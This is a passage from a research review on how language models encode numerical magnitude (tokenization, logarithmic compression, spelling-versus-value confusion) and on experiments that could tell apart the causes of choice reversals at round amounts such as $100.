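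The tokenizer mattered more when Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, which often take several tokens, the models learned vectors from which a probe could predict the last digit almost perfectly. With numbers of up to three digits, which take one token each, the same probe's accuracy was near chance, and the vectors differed between training runs.

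### Spelling mistaken for value

A model that has learned how a numeral is spelled can confuse its spelling with its value. This causes the errors in the test-tube task of *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, where models chose a concentration that shared more digits with the target over one that was closer in value. The same study collected similarity ratings from six models for all pairs of integers from 0 to 999. It compared the ratings with closeness in value on a logarithmic scale and with edit distance, the smallest number of digits to change, insert or delete to turn one numeral into the other.

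On average across the models, value alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings, spelling alone for 21%, and both together for 73%. Spelling alone accounted for 31% when the prompt wrapped the numbers in "str()", which marks text in programming, and 16% when it used "int()", which marks an integer.

In the two Llama 3.1 models, every number in this range is a single token, so shared tokens can't explain the influence of spelling. The study assumes that all six models tokenize these numbers this way, but this is doubtful for Mixtral, since Mistral 7B uses one token per digit. By edit distance, 199 is closer to 299 than to 200, because it differs from 299 in one digit and from 200 in all three. A choice that depended partly on spelling could therefore change abruptly at 200, whether the model splits numbers into digits or not.

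The test-tube task is the closest of these experiments to a choice between offers. Llama-3.1-8B made the spelling error in 47% of cases with five-digit numbers, and still made it in 37% with three-digit numbers, which its tokenizer doesn't split. The difference may not come from the split, because the longer numerals also have more digits to match.

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found the same problem in embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector so that a program can compare texts. The similarity between two numbers' vectors matched the similarity of their spellings more closely than that of their values, even in recent large models.

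### Jumps without a change in the token count

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* tested whether models' internal vectors jump where numbers gain a digit. The study compared the distances between each model's vectors for different numbers with two formulas. One depends only on the ratio between the numbers, and the other adds a constant if the numbers lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Adding the constant improved the fit at both 10 and 100 in all six models. At 100 it raised the average rank correlation by 0.16 to 0.48, compared with at most 0.04 at 150, where the number of digits stays the same.

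The two Llama 3 models in the study have a single token for 99 and a single token for 100. Adding the constant still raised their correlations by more than 0.3, a larger increase than in three of the four models whose token count does change at 100. A jump therefore doesn't require a change in the number of tokens, and might come from the extra digit or from the way people use the number 100. The paper states at one point that the token count changes at 100 in every tokenizer tested, but this contradicts its own list of the models where it changes.

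The jump may be small compared with the effect of a number's overall size. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a related experiment in which the number of digits accounted for 8% to 15% of the variation in such distances, while size on a logarithmic scale accounted for 55% to 63%.

The boundary also affected the models' logits. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was asked which of two numbers was larger, the logits of the two answers were 8.39 apart on average if the numbers lay on opposite sides of the boundary and 7.77 apart if they didn't. The model was right at least 99.9% of the time, so this difference of 0.62 had practically no effect on its answers. A difference of that size could reverse a choice between two offers with nearly equal logits, but the study didn't test such choices.

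Tokenization also seems to matter little when models compare quantities in different units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* found consistent patterns across Qwen3 and Olmo 3, although Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits and Olmo 3 mostly splits them into multi-digit chunks.

### What tokenization predicts for choices

Suppose a model that reads numerals in chunks of digits accepts a fee of $999 but refuses one of $1000. If the token boundary causes the flip, the flip should move or disappear when the same amounts are written in a way that changes the tokens.

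| Form | Lower amount | Higher amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 999 | 100 · 0 |
| Dollars with a comma | 999 | 1 · , · 000 |
| Cents, without commas | 999 · 00 | 100 · 000 |

Adding a comma to $1000 is a weak test of whether the token count causes the flip, because the count still rises, from one token for 999 to three for 1,000 instead of two for 1000. In cents, both amounts have two tokens, so a flip caused by the token count should disappear at $1000. It might reappear at $10, where 999 cents becomes 1000 cents. Writing the amounts in words removes the numerals, but "nine hundred ninety-nine dollars" is longer than "one thousand dollars".

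Above 1000, adding commas is a more informative test of whether tokenization causes a flip. If a model flips between $1009 and $1010 because the first token changes from 100 to 101, it shouldn't flip between $1,009 and $1,010, which both begin with the token 1.

Changing the unit doesn't separate the effect of tokenization from that of roundness, because 1000 cents is as round a numeral as 1000 dollars. Comparing models with different tokenizers can help, and 100 is a better test amount than 1000. Going from 99 to 100 raises the token count from two to three in a model that splits numerals into single digits, but leaves it at one in a model that splits them into longer chunks. If both kinds of model flip at 100, the token count alone can't be the cause. If only the single-digit models flip there, tokenization becomes a more likely cause, though a single pair of models would prove little because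 they also differ in training and size.

The experiments on tokenization measured arithmetic, comparisons of size, similarity ratings and internal vectors. None of them tested whether a model's choice changed when an offer was rewritten with a comma, in words or in another unit. The waiting-room experiment by Cedro and colleagues couldn't have located a flip at €1,000, because that was the highest refund they offered and the next highest was about €911. In one published case, Qwen3-4B switched to the later payment between $924 and $925. The token count can't have caused that switch, because the model's tokenizer split both numerals into three digits.

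## Compressed representations of size

Going from $1 to $2 doubles the amount, while going from $924 to $925 adds about 0.1%. A model that represents amounts on a proportional scale should hardly respond to the extra dollar at $924. Several studies have found this kind of scale in models' internal vectors, but there is much less evidence that it affects what models choose.

### Weber's law and the human number line

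Weber's law, which dates from 1834, states that the smallest difference a person can detect between two stimuli is proportional to their size:

ΔS / S = k,

where S is the size of the stimulus, ΔS is the smallest detectable difference and k is the Weber fraction. Someone with a k of 0.2 can just tell 10 dots from 12, but needs 120 dots to notice a difference from 100. On a logarithmic scale these two pairs are equally far apart, because ln(12/10) and ln(120/100) are both 0.18. Many psychologists therefore think that people represent numbers on a mental line with logarithmic spacing.

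Children's drawings of number lines seem to support this. *Fast or Slow?* reports that kindergarteners who mark numbers on a line from 0 to 100 give too much room to the small ones, and that their spacing becomes mostly linear by about fourth grade. *Money counts* describes a study of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words. They spaced the numerals of their own language logarithmically, but those with more years of schooling spaced Portuguese numerals linearly.

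These placements may not reflect an internal scale, since people could be judging proportions along the drawn line. Another account fits the children's results with two straight segments, one for units and one for tens, with a bend where the tens begin. A logarithmic curve has no such special point.

Human choices about money also depend partly on ratios. In *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude*, De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) offered 30 people a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 28 Swiss francs and a 55% chance of a larger one. They measured each person's indifference point as the ratio between the two payments, and traced part of the variation in choices to noise in how the brain represents the amounts. But the ratio changed with the stakes when people saw the risky payment first and had to remember it. They were then,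 on average, risk-seeking at the lowest stakes and risk-averse at the highest. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* reports that people are also less precise when the amounts come from a wider range.

Language models lack this source of variation, because their one-word answers to the same prompt vary almost entirely because of sampling. Compression can therefore affect such an answer only by changing how much the log-odds shift as the amount changes.

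### Projecting hidden states onto a line

A model's hidden state is an internal vector of thousands of numbers, so researchers often project it onto a single line to see how the model spaces different amounts. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which the vectors vary most, while partial least squares (PLS) finds the line that best tracks a target the researchers supply, such as the amounts themselves.

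In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) used both methods on six models. Each prompt gave three examples of a number followed by an equals sign and the same number, then a new number and an equals sign. They took the vector at the last equals sign, where the model was about to repeat the new number. The first group of numbers ran from 1 to 20, and the other groups were around successive powers of ten.

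AlQuabeh and colleagues measured compression with β, the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows. If the line spaces numbers evenly, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100, so β is 10. Logarithmic spacing makes the gaps equal, so β is 1. A value below 1 means stronger compression than logarithmic spacing. The table also gives the rank correlation between the numbers and their PCA positions, which is 1 if the line preserves their order perfectly.

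| Model | Rank correlation, PCA | β, PCA | β, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the PCA values above 1 as closer to linear spacing, but even 1.33 is far from the 10 that linear spacing would give. By their measure, five of the models have roughly logarithmic or stronger compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, the line preserves the order of the numbers so poorly that its β means little.

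PLS gives higher values because it finds a line that matches the amounts, which favours even spacing. The same vectors can therefore look more or less compressed depending on which line is used. The PCA results show only that the amounts are compressed along the direction of greatest variation, not that the model relies on that direction.

The length of the numerals could also explain part of the pattern. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random letters of matching length. In Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings had a rank correlation of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, almost the same as the numbers, though the line explained only half as much of the variation in their vectors. The number of digits grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount, so a model that recorded only the number of digits would also have a β near 1. Its representation would jump at 100 and then stay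 the same through 999. Numbers clustered around powers of ten can't distinguish these steps from a smooth logarithmic curve.

### Distances between numbers

Cacioli measured distances between whole vectors, which avoided having to choose a line. The study used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, many of them between powers of ten, and averaged each number's vectors over five sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity". It then compared all 325 pairwise distances with formulas based on the difference between the two numbers, between their logarithms, or between their powers, |m^β − n^β|.

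In the upper 16 layers of both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the logarithmic formula always fitted better than the linear one. In Llama's best layers, it accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in the distances, compared with 14% to 32% for the linear formula. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the logarithmic formula accounted for less of the variation, up to 54% in most of the upper layers, but still fitted better than the linear one. The best exponent for the power formula was about 0.01 in all three models, which makes the formula practically logarithmic, because (x^β − 1)/β approaches ln x as β approaches zero.

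The base version of Llama had equally strong compression, so it arises before instruction tuning. Cacioli links the compression to how often numbers occur in text. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of an integer n was roughly proportional to n^−0.77. A system with limited precision makes smaller errors on average if it represents common values most precisely, and here those are the small ones. Testing this explanation would require training models on text with different number frequencies, which Cacioli didn't do.

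Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied only the numbers from 1 to 9, in sentences about many tasks, including counting, comparison and arithmetic. They used BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, all without instruction tuning. The vectors for two numbers were less similar the further apart the numbers were, but this would also be true if the numbers were evenly spaced along a line. A better sign of compression is the size effect, in which 8 and 9 are more similar than 1 and 2. BERT showed this effect in every task they fitted. Qwen2.5-Math showed it in sentences about one number being bigger than another, but not in sentences about one being smaller.

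Hu and colleagues also found that the nine numbers keep nearly the same arrangement from task to task. They rotated, shifted and rescaled the vectors from one task to match those from another. The average mismatch was 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 after they shuffled the numbers. But in Qwen2.5-Math the tasks mostly used separate directions, so a direction that tracks size in a sentence about apples may not track the size of a fee. Hu and colleagues ran no causal test.

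*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* reports similarity ratings that also show compression. Logarithmic distance and spelling together explained 73% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 57% for ordinary distance and spelling. But similarity ratings don't measure choices, and a model may rate 900 and 950 as similar but prefer to pay 900.

### The dispute over linear codes

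The title of *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) appears to contradict these results. The researchers gave Llama-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and fitted linear probes to estimate each number from the model's vectors. The estimates correlated very strongly with the true values. More flexible probes did no better, which is why the researchers call the encoding linear.

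Zhu and colleagues' linear probes predicted log₂(x) instead of x in all their experiments. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the entries in a vector, and "linear" describes that sum, not the spacing of the amounts. Their results are therefore compatible with a logarithmic code. Cacioli writes that Zhu and colleagues found that linear targets fit better than logarithmic ones, but their paper doesn't report this.

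AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli both suggest that a code can be logarithmic overall and still look linear over a short range, because ln(1 + δ) ≈ δ for small δ. On a logarithmic scale, 105 lies 51.2% of the way from 100 to 110, close to the 50% of a linear scale. But 505, the midpoint of 10 and 1,000 on a linear scale, lies 85% of the way between them on a logarithmic one. This may explain why experiments on narrow ranges find linear codes. Zhu and colleagues' result doesn't need this explanation, because their numbers ran from tens to billions and they took logarithms first.

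A linear probe can fit well even when the code is curved. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of the characters in a line of text. A linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count, but the average vectors for each count followed a curve that twisted through about six dimensions.

Zhu and colleagues' probes were also imprecise, with fewer than half of the estimates in every layer falling within 1% of the true value. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the estimates formed horizontal bands, one for each length of numeral, and by layer 10 they were close to the true values. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number from its length, then refines the estimate. The staircase and the smooth curve may therefore both exist, in different layers, and Levy and Geva's digit-by-digit code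 could exist alongside them.

### What compression implies for choices

If a model's choice depends directly on a logarithmic code, its sensitivity should depend on the ratio between amounts. Suppose the log-odds of accepting a cost x are

b · ln(x*/x),

where x* is the switch point and b is the sensitivity. This is the usual logistic curve with ln x in place of x, so the probability of accepting is

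P = 1 / (1 + (x/x*)^b).

For this probability to fall from 90% to 10%, the log-odds must fall by 4.39, so ln x must rise by 4.39/b. The cost must therefore grow by a factor of exp(4.39/b), whatever the switch point. If b is 4, for example, the factor is 3.

| Switch point | Accepts 90% of the time | Accepts 10% of the time | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5.77 | $17.32 | $11.55 |
| $100 | $57.70 | $173 | $115 |
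| $1,000 | $577 | $1,732 | $1,155 |

An extra dollar lowers this model's log-odds by 0.38 at $10 but by 0.004 at $1,000. With a linear code and a constant slope, the drop would be the same at both prices. Compression can explain why a model barely distinguishes between two large fees, even if it would reliably reject the same increase on a small fee.

The derivation assumes that the log-odds are a linear function of the compressed code. But later layers could undo the compression before the model chooses, just as a person can read two values off a logarithmic chart and subtract them correctly.

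Choices that depend on ratios also don't prove that a model represents numbers on a compressed scale. Most people value an extra $100 less when they already have $10,000 than when they have $200, and a model could learn to treat money the same way even if it represented every amount exactly. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by varying a quantity whose value should rise in direct proportion to the number, such as the number of lives a policy saves.

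### Coarse grids and jumps at 100

Compression can make a gradual change look abrupt if the experimenter tests amounts that are too far apart. In the next illustration, b is still 4, but the switch point is $31.62, halfway between $10 and $100 on a logarithmic scale.

| Cost | Probability of accepting |
|---|---|
| $10 | 99% |
| $20 | 86% |
| $30 | 55% |
| $40 | 28% |
| $50 | 14% |
| $100 | 1% |
| $1,000 | under 0.001% |

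Testing only $10, $100 and $1,000 would show acceptance falling from 99% to 1% in a single step. Results at the four amounts from $20 to $50 show that nothing special happens at $100.

Equal steps in dollars can make a reversal look much sharper at small amounts than at large ones, even when the code and the sensitivity are the same. With the same b and a grid of $100, $200, $300 and so on, a switch point of $150 makes acceptance fall from 84% at $100 to 24% at $200. If the switch point is $950, acceptance falls only from 55% at $900 to 45% at $1,000.

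Amounts that rise by a constant percentage avoid this distortion. In the waiting-room experiment by Cedro and colleagues, each refund was about 10% larger than the last. If a model's log-odds rose with the logarithm of the refund and b were 4, its choice probability would take about 12 of the 100 steps to rise from 10% to 90%. The grid was fine enough to distinguish such a gradual change from a flip between neighbouring refunds, but with only five answers per refund, the measured shares would be noisy.

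A smooth compressed code doesn't predict a jump at 100. With b at 4, raising the cost from 99 to 100 lowers the log-odds by 0.0402, compared with 0.0406 from 98 to 99 and 0.0398 from 100 to 101. Raising it from 97 to 100 changes the choice probability by at most 3 percentage points. Under greedy decoding, the answer would still flip at 100 if the switch point lay between 99 and 100, but making the offer better or worse should then move the flip. If a model switches at 100 for many offers of different value, smooth compression can't be the explanation.

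But compression can make a small jump from another cause matter more. Suppose a round-number effect lowers the log-odds by 0.5 at $1,000 and above. With b at 4, every model whose switch point would otherwise lie between $1,000 and $1,133 now flips exactly at $1,000. The same effect at $10 would move only the switch points between $10 and $11.33. Flips at large round amounts may therefore be common even if roundness changes the log-odds only slightly.

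### Whether the choice uses the code

A probe can recover an amount from a model's vectors even if the model doesn't use that information in its answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580. In seven open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, linear probes identified the larger number with 94% to 99% accuracy, but the models' answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number.

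Some probes estimated each number's logarithm separately. Comparing these estimates was a poor way to tell which number was larger when the two differed by less than a factor of two, and no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%. Probes trained directly on the comparison did better, especially in four of the models. A model can thus contain both an approximate code for size and a more precise comparison. If a choice between two fees relied on the precise comparison, it might not show the weak sensitivity that compression predicts.

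Training may help models use the information that a probe can read from their vectors when they answer. Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the comparison task, which raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%. When the training also rewarded vectors that a probe could read easily, the average rose to 95%, though one of the seven models did slightly worse. The researchers didn't edit the vectors while the models were answering, so the result doesn't show which representation the models used to answer.

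Cacioli did edit them. The models had to pick the larger of two quantities, written as expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20 and Qwen's was 0.18, both within the usual human range of 0.10 to 0.25, though the estimates are very uncertain. Mistral's was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio. Mistral also did no better than chance when comparing ordinary numerals, although its vectors had the same logarithmic spacing.

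Cacioli then pushed Llama's vectors along a direction that tracked the logarithm of the number. At layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as pushing them in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. Cacioli concludes that Llama uses the early layers to compare numbers and that the later, clearer pattern serves some other purpose.

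The Mistral results support that conclusion less strongly. The effect also shrank in Mistral's later layer, but the effect of random directions shrank as well, and the ratio between them fell only from 2.9 to 2.3. The direction is also uncertain, because the probe had 4,096 weights to fit only 26 numbers, and many different directions would have fitted them perfectly.

Addition gives a clearer example of a model not using information that can be read from its vectors. Mistral-7B reads numbers one digit at a time, and Zhu and colleagues could estimate the value of the number so far from the vector at each digit. While the model was adding 5678 and 1234, they replaced the vector at the digit 7 with the corresponding vector from a run where the first number was 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number had become 5698. The replacement vector contained information about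 the value 999, but the addition used only the single digit 9.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a graded code for character count to make a yes-or-no decision about whether the next word fits on a line of fixed width. The features that track the count cover wider ranges as it rises, so the code is less precise for long lines, much as human number perception is less precise for large numbers. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters. Replacing the average vector for a count of 42 with the averages for other counts changed whether the model started a new line. Replacing only the part in the six dimensions that carry the count was enough.

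The decision can be abrupt because the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word, so "tin" fits where "aluminum" doesn't. A stated budget could work similarly, with the model representing the fee on a smooth scale but switching its choice sharply when the fee exceeds the limit. But the model has to compute the character count, while a fee appears in the prompt as a numeral, so the model could also use its digits. To show that a choice about a fee uses the compressed code, an experimenter would have to shift the model's vectors along that code during the decision and check that the log-odds change as they do when the fee itself changes.

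## Experiments that separate the causes

In an illustrative case, a model can pay a fee to avoid sorting a long list of addresses. The prompt gives the range of fees as $0 to $200, and the model answers "Pay" or "Sort". It answers "Pay" at $99 and "Sort" at $100. This flip could come from any of the five causes or from the search that found it.

A binary search between $0 and $200 starts at $100. Suppose the model would usually pay up to $140 but happens to refuse at $100. If it then pays every lower fee the search tries, the search ends between $99 and $100. To rule out this error, the experimenter has to ask about every fee from $97 to $103, repeatedly and in both orders, or read the log-odds.

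If the flip persists, the shape of the log-odds curve narrows down the possible causes. Anchoring or compression alone would produce a smooth decline that happens to cross zero near $100. Roundness, a salient threshold or tokenization would produce an unusual step there.

### What each cause predicts

The table assumes that the model reads one digit per token and that the experimenter converts every amount in the prompt when changing the unit. One Hong Kong dollar is worth 13 US cents, so $100 becomes about HK$769. "Same value" means that the switch point stays at the equivalent of $100.

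| Change | Anchoring | Roundness | Salient threshold | Tokenization | Compression | Search artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar from $97 to $103 | smooth curve | step or dip at $100 | step at $100 or $101 | step at $100 | smooth curve | no stable flip |
| Cents | same value | step at 10,000 | same value | step at 10,000 | same value | unpredictable |
| Hong Kong dollars | same value | steps at HK$700 and HK$800 | same value, if the prompt states the limit | step at HK$1,000 | same value | unpredictable |
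| Words | same value | step stays | step stays | no step | same value | unpredictable |
| $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01 | smooth curve | step or dip at $100.00 | step at $100.00 or $100.01 | step at $100.00 | smooth curve | no stable flip |
| Irrelevant 20 or 180 earlier in the prompt | moves towards that number | step stays | step stays | step stays | same value | unpredictable |
| Top of the range raised from $200 to $274 | moves up | step stays | moves to $137, if the threshold is the midpoint | step stays | same value | moves if the search range changes |
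| Task twice as long | moves up | step stays | step stays | step stays | moves up | unpredictable |
| Matched base model | probably similar | may differ | may differ | probably similar | probably similar | no match |

Converting the amounts to cents can't separate roundness from tokenization here either, but converting them to Hong Kong dollars can. The nearest multiples of 100, HK$700 and HK$800, are worth $91 and $104, and the number of digits doesn't change until HK$1,000, which is worth $130.

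Adding a 20 or a 180 to the prompt shows whether an anchor can move the switch point, but not whether anchoring explains the original switch at $100. To test that, the experimenter has to change the numbers that were already in the prompt, such as the $200.

Replacing numerals with words can also help test what individual neurons in the model respond to. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) selected neurons that respond most strongly to particular numbers written in digits, then measured whether they respond the same way to the number words. A neuron that responds to "17" but not to "seventeen" probably tracks the token rather than the quantity.

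The roundness column leaves open whether a round fee makes the model more or less willing to pay, because human habits are a poor guide. People often read a round price as approximate, but *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) reports a large effect in the opposite direction, with round numbers favouring an exact reading.

The base model is most useful for testing tokenization. It normally shares a tokenizer with its instruction-tuned version, so if only the tuned model has the step, tokenization can't be the whole cause. But a missing step in the base model is hard to interpret, because base models often fail to answer the question. In the marble problems by Lovering and colleagues, base models put only 30% to 54% of the probability on the two possible colours, while tuned models put 54% to 100% on them. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden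 States*, the base version of Llama-3-8B had nearly the same internal boundary at 10 as the tuned version, but it chose by position when asked which of two numbers was larger.

### Two sets of results

In the first invented set of results, the log-odds of paying fall by 0.03 with each extra dollar, except between $99 and $100, where they fall by 1.50, from 1.00 to −0.50. This drop rules out a search artefact, and neither anchoring nor smooth compression alone can explain it.

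The experimenter then changes the top of the stated range from $200 to $274. The step at $100 disappears, and a step of the same size appears between $136 and $137. Since 137 isn't round and has as many digits as 136, neither roundness nor tokenization can explain the new step. 137 is the midpoint of the new range, so the model has taken its threshold from the range in the prompt. Another prompt, with fees from $40 to $274, would show whether the threshold is the midpoint, which would now be $157, or half the maximum, which would still be $137.

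The second invented set has the same step at $100, but here the step stays there when the range changes and when a 20 or a 180 appears earlier in the prompt. Doubling the length of the task raises the log-odds by 0.6 at every fee, so the model now pays $100 and its answer flips between $103 and $104. The log-odds still have a step of 1.5 at $100, but an experimenter who recorded only the answers might conclude that the model was weighing the fee against the task and that nothing special happened at that amount.

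In Hong Kong dollars, there is a step of 1.4 at HK$1,000 but none at HK$700, HK$769 or HK$800. A limit worth $100 would have produced a step at HK$769, and a general effect of multiples of 100 would have produced steps at HK$700 and HK$800. Tokenization or an effect of roundness limited to powers of ten could still explain the step.

When the experimenter writes the fees in words, the step at "one hundred dollars" shrinks from 1.5 to 0.7. The step would disappear if it came only from how the numerals are tokenized, and it would stay at 1.5 if it came only from roundness. Both causes might contribute, or the model might respond less to fees in words generally. Testing more amounts in ordinary numerals can't settle this, because the number of digits changes only at powers of ten, which are also round numbers.

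The experimenter could write the lower fee as $099, so that both fees have three digits and three tokens. If the step stays at 1.5, roundness is the better explanation. If the step disappears, the cause is either the number of tokens or the number of written digits, and testing a model that reads 99 and 100 as one token each could help show which. But prices with a leading zero are rare, so the model may react to the zero itself.

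### What happened when researchers changed the numbers

In the closest published case, Cedro and colleagues found that some models tended to reject refunds of exactly €10, €100 and €1,000, most clearly DeepSeek-V3 in the waiting scenario and Llama 3.3 70B in the food-delivery scenario. The rejections form lines across the charts at these amounts, so acceptance seems to dip there and recover at higher amounts. This is evidence against tokenization as the cause, because €110 has as many digits as €100. It is consistent with an effect of roundness or of the special status of powers of ten.

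The models may also have reacted to the format of the offer. The prompt stated every refund in euros and cents, so €10 would appear as "10 euros and 0 cents", which looks strange. Most of the other amounts included some cents because each was a constant percentage higher than the last. Testing €11 and €37 in the same format would check whether the "0 cents" mattered, as would writing "€10". When the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, the rejections became much rarer in DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, but the boundary between acceptance and refusal became noisier in all six models.

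In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) changed the currency in a choice between hotel rooms. Each of their 240 questions offered two rooms that differed in features such as the view, the floor and the cancellation policy. The prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 in steps of HK$400. The researchers estimated how much each feature was worth to a model by dividing the feature's effect on the choice by the effect of the price.

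They then converted the prices to US dollars at 13 cents per Hong Kong dollar, which turned round prices such as HK$1,600 and HK$2,400 into $208 and $312. The estimates for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly stayed similar. Exceptions included GPT-4o's value for hotel club access, which became more extreme, and one run in which Llama preferred lower floors.

So roundness doesn't seem to drive these models' general trade-off between price and comfort. But the experiment couldn't have detected a flip like the one at $100, because the prices were HK$400 apart and the method fits a single slope to all of them. A jump at one price would only make that slope slightly steeper or shallower.

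The description of a feature mattered more than the currency. When the researchers removed the words about breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

Another approach is to change all the amounts but keep their ratio. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to choose between a sum now and a larger sum later. They multiplied both sums by each of eight factors from 0.3 to 8, so an offer of $100 now or $200 later also appeared as $30 or $60 and as $800 or $1,600. The model should switch at the same ratio every time if it compares ratios, but at certain dollar amounts if it reacts to particular numerals.

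Mráz and Shenk combined the eight versions when they calculated the switch points, so their published averages don't show which pattern occurred. They found that choices sometimes reversed more than once as the later sum grew, so they averaged over the whole range of ratios rather than rely on a single crossing. They gave delays in days where possible, since "a year" also has a calendar meaning that "365 days" lacks.

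### New units and near-ties

Changing the currency changes the typical prices and round sums, but models may also handle the new currency less well. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that models performed best, on average, in the currency and units they used by default. If the step disappears in Hong Kong dollars, the reason may be that the model is worse at judging what the fee is worth in that currency.

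An invented currency has no familiar prices. Yechiam and Tarabeih told models about two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tanas, and added that people preferred one of them. An experimenter could adapt this by leaving out the preference and setting a rate of 7.69 Tenits to the dollar. The model would then have to convert the fee, which adds another source of error.

Changing how numerals look can also make them harder for a model to understand. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that unfamiliar scripts and formats lowered accuracy in arithmetic even though the problems stayed the same. Examples with numbers helped the models, but explicit hints didn't. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, writing numbers in base 4 made GPT-4o's and Llama-3.1-70B's similarity ratings depend more on how the numbers were spelled than on their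 value. The experimenter should therefore check after each change of format that the model can still tell which of two fees is higher. If it needs examples, the numbers in them may act as anchors.

The amount can also change what the model assumes about the offer. Most of the models that Cedro and colleagues tested undervalued or rejected money offered for no inconvenience, and when asked why, they often called the offer suspicious. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites evidence that changing a product's price can change what a model assumes about details the prompt leaves out, including the prices of competing products. A higher fee might therefore lead the model to assume a longer list of addresses, which would make it more willing to pay. Stating the list's length in the prompt would prevent this.

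Any change of wording can reverse a choice that is close to a tie. Cedro and colleagues found by accident that a single space changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer from accept to reject at temperature zero. When they put the waiting offer in the first person, as a request from the user, GPT-4o's switch point fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while DeepSeek-V3's rose from €1.82 to €4.41. Llama's switch point was €0.96 in English, but in Chinese Llama refused every amount up to €1,000.

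*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) measured this sensitivity in twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models chose between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. A sentence before the question presented the purchase either as a pleasure, such as a treat, or as a practical matter. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the better product when the purchase was presented as a pleasure. The effect was largest where the model otherwise had no clear preference.

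Sun and colleagues also raised the price of the better product in ten equal percentage steps until it had doubled. Models then chose it 15 percentage points less often on average. The analysis fitted a single slope to the logarithm of the price within each context, so it measures how sensitive models are to price but wouldn't reveal a sudden change at a particular amount.

To separate a step from a general shift, the experimenter can compare the change at $100 with the changes on either side. If ℓ(x) is the log-odds of paying a fee of x dollars, the excess step is

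E = [ℓ(99) − ℓ(100)] − ½ {[ℓ(98) − ℓ(99)] + [ℓ(100) − ℓ(101)]}.

In the invented results, E is 1.50 − 0.03, or 1.47. A rewording that adds the same amount to the log-odds at every fee may move the flip, but it leaves E unchanged. The experimenter should also measure E after edits that shouldn't matter, such as an extra space or "charge" instead of "fee". If E varies as much after these edits as it does after a change of currency, the result from the currency change isn't evidence of anything.

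### How many answers are enough

Suppose the logits are hidden, and the model pays in 60% of runs at $99 and 40% at $100. The number of answers needed at each fee to detect this difference is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. This gives

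n = 2.80² × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.20² = 94.1,

so the experimenter needs 95 answers at each fee, split between the two orders of the options. With 50 answers, the chance of detecting the jump is only about 53%. Cedro and colleagues collected five per offer, so a 20-point jump in their data could be a single different answer.

The seven fees from $97 to $103 form six neighbouring pairs. If the experimenter tests all six at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises z₁ to 2.64 and the requirement to 146 answers per fee. For the 99 pairs on a grid of 100 amounts, the requirement is 224 answers per fee. If a first run suggests a jump at $100, the experimenter can instead collect new answers only at $99 and $100, which requires no correction.

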